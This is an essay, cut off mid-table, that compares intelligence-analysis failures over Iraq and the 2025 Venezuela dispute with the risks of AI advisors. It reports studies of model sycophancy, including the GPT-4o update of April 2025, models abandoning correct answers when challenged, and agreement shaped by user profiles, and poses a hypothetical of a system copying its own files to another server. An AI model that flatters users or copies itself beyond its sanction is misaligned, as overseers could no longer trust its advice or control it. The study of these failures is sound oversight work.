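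Layering also occurred between subjects. Reports about biological weapons swayed the chemical-weapons analysts because, as one of them told the presidential commission, a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Much of their confidence about chemical weapons therefore came from confidence about biological ones, which depended largely on Curveball. The estimate presented the two findings as separate, so a reader could easily have taken each as support for the other.

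The arithmetic of layering is simple but easy to forget. Suppose a conclusion requires four steps, each of which is 80% likely if the steps before it are correct. The probability that all four are correct is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If a conclusion depends on four steps, each with an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 41% chance of being true. On ODNI's scale, each step is at the top of the range for "likely", but the conclusion is "unlikely". At 55% per step, the bottom of the range for "likely", the conclusion's probability falls to 9%, and even at 95% per step it is only 81%. An author can therefore correctly call every step "likely" and still lead the reader to a conclusion that is probably false.

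A broken chain does not make its conclusion false, however. Iraq could have had chemical weapons without having germ weapons. The full calculation has to include that possibility:

P(chemical) = P(chemical if germ) × P(germ) + P(chemical if no germ) × P(no germ)

Suppose, using invented figures, that Iraq is 80% likely to have germ weapons, and that it is 80% likely to have chemical weapons if it has germ weapons and 30% likely if it does not. The overall probability of chemical weapons is then 0.64 + 0.06, or 70%. If the main informant on germ weapons proves unreliable and the probability of germ weapons falls to 30%, the probability of chemical weapons should fall to 0.24 + 0.21, or 45%. Analysts can make this revision only if someone has recorded that the judgment about chemical weapons depends on the one about germ weapons.

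### Layering between AI agents

Organizations increasingly divide work among AI agents, with one collecting facts, another analyzing them, and a third writing the report. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents, all running on a small OpenAI model. They gave it questions about companies' financial filings and planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output.

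In one example, the researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates from the wrong figure that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer adds that the company faced "significant cost headwinds" and mentions supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, who has no access to the filings, praises the reasoning. The error began as a number that could be checked, but a reader who doubted the resulting explanation would not know which number to look up.

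GPT-4o, which had to spot errors without seeing the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted numbers in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% after the review. Some of this decline may be harmless, because GPT-4o can't flag an error that has dropped out of the text. In a similar chain that Singh and Pawar ran without checks, about 40% of the planted errors were gone from the final report.

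They then added a simple program that compared numbers with the correct values. When the program ran only at the end, 58.4% of the errors survived, compared with 60.7% without any check. When it ran after every handoff and passed corrections on, 16.2% survived. The final check could only detect errors, not correct them, which makes the contrast less impressive. A final check that could send the report back might have done much better. More informatively, the program caught 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff but only 10.7% at the last, when prose had replaced most of the numbers. This gives overseers a good reason to check facts before an advisor starts drawing conclusions from them.

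In Iraq, the first layer was often an uncertain judgment rather than a false number, so planted errors are only part of the problem. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how that uncertainty gets lost. An agent that barely prefers one database to another sends the same query as an agent that is sure of its choice, and the next agent sees only the query. Shi and colleagues report that every model they tested was less overconfident when it also received a signal of the previous agent's uncertainty.

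Some researchers argue that a single score is too crude to convey an agent's confidence, and propose that agents pass on part of their internal numerical state. This might help the next agent, but an overseer could not read it. A sentence such as "60% likely, because the two logs disagree about the time" carries less information but is far easier to question.

Repeated rewriting can also remove expressions of doubt, even when no one adds any analysis. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, almost all of the change came in the first round. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) examined chains of translation and found that adding languages or models often increased the distortion. A record of where each claim came from might help. *Tracking and Limiting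 Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out a test that compares five agents that pass on only text with five that also pass on the source. To prevent layering, the record would need to include the original probability as well as the original document.

### Scoring AI forecasts

A natural reply is that an organization can score thousands of an AI advisor's forecasts, and so hold the advisor accountable in a way that analysts rarely were.

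The Brier score suits this purpose because it rewards honesty. Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of event occur. A forecaster who always says 90% is off by 0.1 when the event happens and by 0.9 when it does not, while one who says 70% is off by 0.3 or 0.7:

Saying 90%: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Lower scores are better, so the overconfident forecaster does worse, scoring no better than someone who always answers "50%". By exaggerating, the forecaster loses all the benefit of knowing that these events usually happen. No other answer beats 70%, so a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to report a higher or lower number.

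Testing calibration takes many forecasts, because a model can look well calibrated on a few by luck. If a model assigns a 90% probability to each of 10 events that really have a 70% chance, there is still a 15% chance that at least 9 of them will happen and the model will look well calibrated. With 50 such events, the chance that at least 45 will happen is less than 1%. An analyst might need years to make 50 comparable forecasts, while a model can make them in minutes, although the outcomes take just as long to arrive. The questions also have to be reasonably independent, because 50 forecasts about the same election provide much less evidence than 50 about unrelated events.

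This advantage answers much of the worry about vague words and false confidence. But good scores on ordinary questions do not ensure good judgment on unusual ones. A model's errors can change direction between tasks. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models were overconfident on multiple-choice questions and somewhat underconfident on trivia. An overseer who wants to know whether a new AI system will misuse its access to a company's servers has few similar cases with known outcomes, and a model's record on elections or exam questions may not predict its accuracy on this one.

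Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in each of many cases. A forecaster who says 1% gets an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 0% gets 0.0100. The scores are almost identical, yet the second forecaster has told the overseer that no precautions are necessary. A logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty the first time the event occurred. But that penalty comes only after the event, so an overseer worried about a disaster that has never happened cannot rely on either score.

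Scoring should also cover what readers understand. A model might give well-calibrated numbers in a test and then write reports that make its conclusions sound certain. An organization could catch this by asking readers to write down the probability they took from each report, and later scoring those probabilities too. If the model's forecasts score 0.15 and its readers' score 0.22, the difference measures how much information was lost in the writing. If Kent's board had done the same in 1951, it would have discovered the disagreement over "serious possibility" before the estimate went out.

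## Politicization and the pull towards what the reader wants

Advisors can also go wrong because they know which answer the reader would like. Intelligence officers call this politicization, which means bending analysis, openly or subtly, towards what a policy or a powerful reader requires. The crudest form is a direct order to change a conclusion. A reader can also question selectively, accepting welcome answers at once and sending unwelcome ones back for another look. Or the reader can use the analysis selectively, leaving the text unchanged but repeating only the parts that support a policy. Analysts may also anticipate what is welcome and write accordingly, without being asked. Anticipation is the hardest form to investigate, because there is no order to find and the analysts may not notice they are doing it.

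### Hard questions and selective ones

A reader can challenge an estimate without politicizing it. The presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure thought policymakers were entitled to press analysts about the basis for a judgment, even if they did so because they disliked the conclusion. If officials had pressed harder about Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories, they might have learned that nearly all the evidence came from Curveball.

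The trouble starts when only unwelcome answers get this treatment. Suppose that two groups have no link, and that an honest review of the files wrongly finds one 10% of the time. A reader accepts "link" immediately but sends "no link" back, for up to five reviews in all. The chance that the reader ends up with the wrong answer is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

The error rate has quadrupled, although every review was honest. In practice the effect would be smaller, because a team that reviews the same files twice will mostly repeat itself. But an overseer can easily do the same thing with an AI advisor by asking again until it gives a convenient answer. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 99.5%. The overseer can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many times to ask and counting every answer.

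### The dispute over Iraq

The Senate committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials tried to coerce, influence or pressure analysts into changing their judgments on Iraq's weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that this finding divided the committee, which had agreed on almost everything else. But many analysts had reported feeling pressure, especially from the Defense Department and about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They said they were repeatedly told to go back over old reports in case they had missed a connection. In August 2002, staff from the office of Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official who strongly favored the war, attended an analysts' meeting, criticized the CIA for finding no link and presented evidence they said the agency had ignored.

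The committee's Democrats considered that meeting clear evidence of politicization. The Republicans replied that no analyst reported having changed a conclusion. Some analysts also saw the pressure as a demand for care, and the deputy head of the CIA's terrorism analysis office told the committee that it was "to ensure we got this one right". But the Lawrence Journal-World's *Committee to release critical Iraq investigation* reported that others had felt a need to emphasize one piece of evidence over another, which can slant a paper without changing its conclusion.

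The presidential commission questioned the weapons analysts in detail, and all of them said that political pressure had changed none of their judgments. The commission also applied a broader definition of politicization from the CIA's ombudsman, which includes unintentional skewing to please policymakers, and still found none. The testimony is good evidence that analysts weren't directly ordered to change their judgments, since they would remember such an order, but it is weaker evidence that they didn't anticipate what policymakers wanted, since they might never have noticed themselves doing so.

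The Carnegie Endowment pointed to five signs of undue influence: the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, a separate intelligence operation that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon, the speed of the estimate, and its many dissents. The last two are weak evidence, because a Democratic senator, Richard Durbin, had asked for the estimate within three weeks, and the dissents show that agencies could still object. The other three show that officials wanted a particular answer, but they don't show that officials got it by changing the analysts' minds.

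Analysts reported the most pressure on the question of al-Qaeda, yet the committee found the CIA's judgments on it reasonable. The judgments that failed were about weapons. As a rough test, if pressure had been the main cause of error, we would expect the al-Qaeda judgments to have failed instead. However, officials who insisted on a link to al-Qaeda were pushing against what the analysts believed, which gave the analysts a reason to resist. On weapons, the officials and the analysts already agreed. Pressure there would not have changed any conclusions, but it could have discouraged people from checking them.

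The commission found some signs of this. Analysts from the Department of Energy said that nobody had pressed them to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but one said the department had not wanted to deny it publicly just before a war. Analysts at the CIA's center for weapons analysis described managers who rewarded judgments that fit the consensus and discouraged dissent. The problem also extended beyond Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of the center's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's whole analytic directorate.

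After the invasion, an analyst who had concluded that Curveball was a fabricator took the case to managers. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he said the center later asked him to leave. According to another former analyst, managers were slow to give up Curveball's reporting partly because they worried about how doing so would look to the CIA's leaders and to policymakers. They were anticipating their readers' reactions, although this happened too late to affect the estimate.

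Neither inquiry had settled whether officials misused the analysts' intelligence, because the commission had no authority to investigate this and the Senate committee postponed it. In a statement from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), its president, Jessica Mathews, objected that the Senate's report therefore left the unfair impression that the agencies alone were to blame. The committee released the last two reports of its investigation in 2008. In a news release quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, the committee's Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, summarized the findings by saying that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent".

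Of the four forms of politicization, selective use is the best supported by evidence in the Iraq case, and direct orders are the least supported. Anticipating what their readers wanted probably made analysts less willing to question a belief they already held. Overseers can't rely on an advisor's independence to prevent selective use, because a leader can quote one sentence of an honest report and leave out the rest.

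### The Gates hearings and the 2025 dismissals

Politicization can also come from inside an agency. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush nominated Robert Gates, a former senior CIA manager, to lead the CIA. Several former analysts, including Melvin Goodman, told senators that Gates had slanted work on the Soviet Union in the 1980s to suit the Reagan administration. They cited, for example, a 1985 paper that made the case for Soviet involvement in the attempt to kill Pope John Paul II but gave little space to the case against it. Gates denied the accusations, and the Senate confirmed him by 64 votes to 31. Such charges are hard to prove because managers are supposed to challenge and edit drafts. Managers who do this every day also have many more chances to shape a paper than a president who sees only the final version.

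In 2025 each side in a dispute over Venezuela accused the other of politicizing intelligence. The National Intelligence Council had concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. President Trump had claimed that it was, and used the claim to justify deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act. Within weeks of the council's assessment, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025).

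Gabbard's office said it had dismissed the National Intelligence Council officials for opposing Trump, and that Gabbard was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the office gave no examples of their opposition, and each official had more than 25 years of experience. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* reported that Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA's offices to those of her own organization.

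The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. Without examples, outsiders cannot check the office's explanation either. But the effect on other analysts depends less on Gabbard's motive than on what they think it was. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence officers are learning from firings and lost security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. If so, later directors would not need to order changes to analysis, because analysts would already be making them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the dismissals shook morale, but that does not show whether anyone's analysis changed.

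The council's work suffered, at least partly because of a separate conflict between Gabbard's office and the CIA. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025, so decision-makers received fewer reports that combined the agencies' views. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and the CIA has since resumed co-authoring some assessments. Palmer (2026) reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that by October a new director, Jay Clayton, was undoing much of the work of his last two predecessors.

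### How approval can reward agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear or already believe, looks much like an analyst anticipating what a reader wants. A model should agree with a user who is right, so agreement is sycophantic only when the evidence gives reason to correct, qualify or resist what the user says.

One likely cause of sycophancy is training on human approval. Developers show people pairs of a model's answers and record which they prefer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants in 2023 and argued that this process contributes to it, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct.

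Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but less agreeable one 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical treatment, training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by

(55/45)^(1/β)

where β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4. A model that started by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the agreeable one 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and developers also reward accuracy, which pulls the other way. But they show why a weak preference among raters need not stay weak in the model.

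*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong that preference is in three widely used collections of human ratings. An AI grader scored how much each answer validated the user, and it matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of a test sample.

| Ratings | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
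|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on the raters. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. So human approval does not have to reward flattery, and a developer can reduce the problem by choosing raters and examples carefully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings, so they could not say how much even a small gap matters once training has amplified it.

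Some of the tendency exists before any such training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the finished assistant. They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much the claim changed the odds the model gave each option.

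This reveals influence that a count of changed answers would miss. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 times the probability of a particular wrong one, and a user's suggestion cuts that ratio to 3. The model still answers correctly, but the suggestion has reduced the odds by a factor of 6.7, enough to reverse the answer of a model that started at 5 to 1. An assistant may therefore seldom change its answers only because it started with higher odds on them.

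Yao and colleagues found that deferring to claims in a question and giving in to a user's objection have different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every further-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally certain. When the objection named another option, most of the trained versions gave up firmly held answers about as readily as doubtful ones. An objection that offers no evidence should move a doubtful answer more than a firm one, so this looks like compliance.

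Hard questioning is riskier for an overseer of AI than it was for a president, because a model may drop a correct answer when someone merely asks whether it is sure. CIA analysts kept their conclusion about al-Qaeda despite repeated demands to look again. The overseer can still ask for the evidence, or have a fresh copy of the model argue the opposite case, but should not assume that a model has corrected itself when it changes its answer after an objection that gave no reasons.

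### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases.

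OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this, so it relied on the users' approval. The user trial was a poor way to find the fault because it measured whether people liked the model, and the fault was that the model tried too hard to please them. An intelligence agency would have the same problem if it judged its analysts by how satisfied the president was.

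OpenAI later called the decision wrong and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems, even when user trials look good. The company was explaining its own mistake, and it did not publish an experiment that isolated the cause. But it would have little reason to invent the admission that managers overruled experts who had raised concerns.

### Models that know their reader

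An analyst who writes for one president learns what that president believes. AI advisors increasingly receive similar information, because many products add past conversations or a profile of the user to each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of a profile by writing 3,298 messages from fictional users, each designed to invite undeserved agreement. They gave the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

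The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Long conversations with personal content also raised the rate, by about 2 points, while a long discussion of mathematics and science slightly lowered it.

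The models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 14.0% when the user signaled openness to other views and 34.2% when the user did not. An overseer who makes a preference obvious may therefore get worse advice, as might a president known for punishing bad news. Because the users were fictional and the messages were deliberately tempting, these rates do not show how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary use. Several of the models are also no longer current. But comparing identical messages with and without a profile is a fair way to test the profile's effect.

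This creates a dilemma that the presidential commission also saw in intelligence. The head of intelligence has to be close to the president for the analysis to be relevant, but that closeness threatens objectivity. An AI advisor given a profile of an overseer's responsibilities and past decisions can leave out what the overseer already knows, but it can also use the profile to infer what the overseer would like to hear. One compromise is to include the profile when the model chooses what to explain and leave it out when the model judges whether something is true.

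### Why people prefer agreeable advice

People have trouble noticing sycophancy because they like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions, on average, 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that each of these posters had behaved badly, but the models affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

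They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the affirming AI rated their own conduct as more justified, by about one point on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

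Participants nevertheless rated the affirming answers as better, trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When people were told that an answer came from an AI, they rated it lower than when they were told it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Making the tone neutral instead of warm did not reduce the influence either.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Personal quarrels also differ from decisions about AI systems, where an overseer can at least look at test results. The finding that applies most directly to AI advisors is that satisfaction is a bad measure of advice. An organization that chooses its AI advisor by asking overseers which they find most helpful may select for agreement, as OpenAI's trial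 did.

### Careers, training and remedies

An analyst who gives in to a reader may fear losing a promotion or a job, and the usual protections for analysts address that fear. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, suggested giving the CIA's director a fixed six-year term, like a central banker's, so that a president could not remove the director for unwelcome conclusions. A model has no career to protect. Its agreement comes from its training and the text it receives, so these protections would not change its answers.

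If users prefer agreeable advisors, however, a company that trains its model to disagree more may lose customers to one that doesn't. This commercial pressure is the counterpart of career pressure, but it acts on the developer during training, so it has already shaped the model by the time an overseer asks a question. An overseer who buys AI advice can counter this pressure by making correct disagreement part of the contract and testing for it.

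An overseer can also test for this pull by deleting the reader's profile and any hint of a preferred answer, then asking the AI again to see whether its conclusion changes. A president cannot run the same test on analysts, because he cannot make them forget who will read their report.

### Steering by the developer

An advisor can also favor the views of whoever controls it, which may differ from the reader's. For an analyst, that person might be a manager or a minister. For an AI advisor, it is the developer that trains the model or the agency that deploys it. Either can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users usually do not see.

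The GPT-4o case shows how quickly this can work. OpenAI's change to the rewards had altered the model's manner over weeks of training. On the Sunday after the release, before withdrawing the update, the company rewrote the system prompt to reduce the flattery. That change was in users' interest, but the same method could make an advisor play down a product's faults or favor a government's policy. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt that directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic.

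Developers can also steer a model without meaning to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading instructions for 20 admirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and used them to train a small Llama model. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also trained a model on instructions that favored its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models trained to favor the values and 36.9% in the others, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this result, and randomly selected values had mixed effects, so the experiment doesn't show how often well-meant instructions have this side effect.

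Steering a machine may attract less attention than steering analysts. When Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, both had long careers, and reporters could ask why they were removed. Changing a system prompt produces no dismissals or dissenting footnotes. But a system prompt is written down, so an inspector with access could compare the old and new versions line by line, which is impossible with an analyst's private guess about what the director wants. Overseers therefore have reason to demand access to the instructions and a record of every change.

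### Is a machine more neutral than an analyst?

A model can favor one side without any motive for doing so, so it isn't necessarily neutral even if it has no party, no ambitions and no boss to fear. Believing that it is neutral can also do harm. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that advice had more influence on those who considered its source objective.

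Neutrality towards the reader is something an overseer can test. Suppose that an AI advisor reviews the same safety file many times. In half the runs the request comes from someone who hopes to approve the system, and in the other half from someone who hopes to reject it. The difference in how often the advisor recommends approval is its tilt:

tilt = approval rate for the hopeful reader − approval rate for the doubtful reader

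If the rates are 80% and 50%, the tilt is 30 points, and the advice depends heavily on who is asking. A good model might score close to zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured rates of inappropriate agreement without a profile that ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so AI models as a group are neither neutral nor sycophantic, and the choice of model matters a great deal.

An advisor with a tilt of zero can still be biased. If its developer trained it to favor approval, it might recommend approval to both readers 90% of the time, even though the file justifies it only half the time. To detect this bias, the overseer needs files whose right decision is already known, including some that should embarrass the developer. Comparing models from several companies can also help, although the models may share the same slant.

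Nobody appears to have run such a test on intelligence analysts, so there is no human score to compare with the machine's. The closest comparison, by Cheng and colleagues, is with strangers on the internet, who had no reason to please the person asking. On the evidence so far, an overseer can call a particular model more neutral on a particular kind of question after testing it both ways, but cannot assume that an advisor is more neutral because it is a machine.

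## How repeated advice changes the reader's own judgment

Bad advice does more damage if it also changes how the reader thinks. Someone who consults the same advisor every day may start asking only the questions the advisor would ask, and may lose the knowledge needed to disagree. Correcting a mistaken report does not undo either change.

### The president's daily briefings

The President's Daily Brief is a collection of short intelligence articles for the president and a few senior officials. In March 2005 the WMD Commission, the presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure, told President George W. Bush that his briefings before the war had overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs. They had repeated doubtful data and used attention-grabbing headlines, some of them more alarming than the text supported. The commission saw only a limited selection of the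 articles, but it found that they had many of the same faults as other intelligence products, in worse form. Like the October 2002 estimate, the articles hid how heavily some claims depended on one source and used information from a known fabricator.

The commission thought that seeing articles in this format every day might make the judgments in them seem more certain than they were. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer typically went out in the same format, so one official's interest could unintentionally lead to many articles and make the subject seem more important to other readers. Suppose that agencies write one article a week on each of two subjects, and an official asks three questions about one of them. Readers may then see four articles on that subject and one on the other, although the agencies have learned nothing new about either.

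Even a cautious reader can drift a long way under repetition. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a program exists, the articles imply 90%, and each article moves the reader a quarter of the remaining distance. After *n* articles the reader's estimate is

90 − 60 × 0.75ⁿ

One article raises the reader's estimate to 45%, and five raise it to 76%. If the last four only repeated the first, the estimate should have stayed at 45%.

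The commission suggested that officials who had already absorbed the daily articles' confident message could also have taken the October 2002 estimate's confidence levels to be higher than intended. The estimate was 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, which discouraged people from reading past the key judgments and gave the impression that plenty of evidence supported them.

The commission inferred these effects from the documents and from how the agencies distributed them. It did not measure what officials believed before and after reading, so its account shows how repetition could have misled them but not how much it did. Repeatedly questioning an AI advisor could mislead an overseer in a similar way, because each new answer may feel like further evidence even when it is based on the same file.

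### Four ways to influence a reader

Advice can change a reader's judgment in at least four ways, and each calls for a different test.

| Mechanism | What happens to the reader | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Considers only the answers that the wording of the question suggests | Ask the same question in different words |
| Anchoring | Stays too close to the first answer | Show different first answers to different people |
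| Automation bias | Gives a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants | Include wrong advice that the reader could detect |
| Skill loss | Can no longer do the task as well alone | Take the machine away |

Any of these can lead an overseer to approve a flawed system because an AI advisor recommended it. A warning that the advisor makes mistakes might reduce automation bias, but it would do little for an overseer who has forgotten how to read the test results or who never thought to ask the question that would have exposed the flaw.

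### Framing and first answers

An essay in the CIA's journal argued in June 2026 that generative AI influences analysts before the analysis itself begins, by shaping how they define a problem and which options they consider. A human colleague does this too, but an AI system can influence their reasoning repeatedly, and more consistently and on a larger scale than any colleague could. It may also draw analysts towards the most common interpretation. These claims are plausible, but the essay bases them on theories of cognition and does not compare analysts who use AI with those who do not.

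In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a related argument about digital systems in general: platforms that reward speed and readability gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and this pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error. This argument is also untested, but if it is right, checking each report for mistakes will not reveal the problem.

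Framing can mislead even when every statement in the advice is true. Suppose an overseer asks an AI advisor whether a new system broke any of its rules during a trial, and the advisor correctly answers no. The overseer may never learn that the system copied its own files to another server, because no rule prohibited it. Asking "What did the system do that its developers did not expect?" could have revealed this. Overseers can partly protect themselves by writing down their questions before they open the advisor's report.

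Overseers can also write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice. But people can become attached to their own first answer too, so whether this helps depends on how good the overseer's unaided judgment is compared with the AI's.

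### Automation bias in a military task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. After some practice, each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants usually then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether each suggestion was right.

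People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its suggestions. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an overseer too trusting before further experience makes them more careful. But the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned.

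In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the suggestion against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong suggestions and adjusted for age, sex, practice performance and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

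Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment does not establish this, because the cadets also scored higher in practice (77% correct, compared with 52% for the civilians) and took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores addresses only some of these differences. Advice from a supposed human analyst changed people's answers almost as often as advice from a supposed AI, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

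The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the advisor as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisors. In this experiment the label gave no clue to whether a suggestion was right, so the cadets' response to it is not a sign of better-calibrated trust. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as one, and in ordinary life they would be right. An overseer who reads that a developer has "extensively tested" its product should ask for the results.

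The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission may be more dangerous for an overseer, who has no advice to question when a monitoring system flags nothing.

More accurate advisors can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an advisor is wrong in 10% of cases and the overseer catches 60% of its errors. The advisor then improves until it is wrong in only 5%, but the overseer relaxes and catches 10%:

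Before: 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of cases end in error

After: 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of cases end in error

The figures are invented, and a large enough improvement in the advisor would outweigh the loss of attention. But an organization can only tell whether a better advisor has improved its decisions by measuring them.

### Showing conclusions or showing evidence

How an advisor presents its work can matter as much as its accuracy. At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted sources, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

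The AI was less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid attempts that gave the same answer as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

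Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different parts of the AI's work. The table shows each group's accuracy on the low-confidence sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
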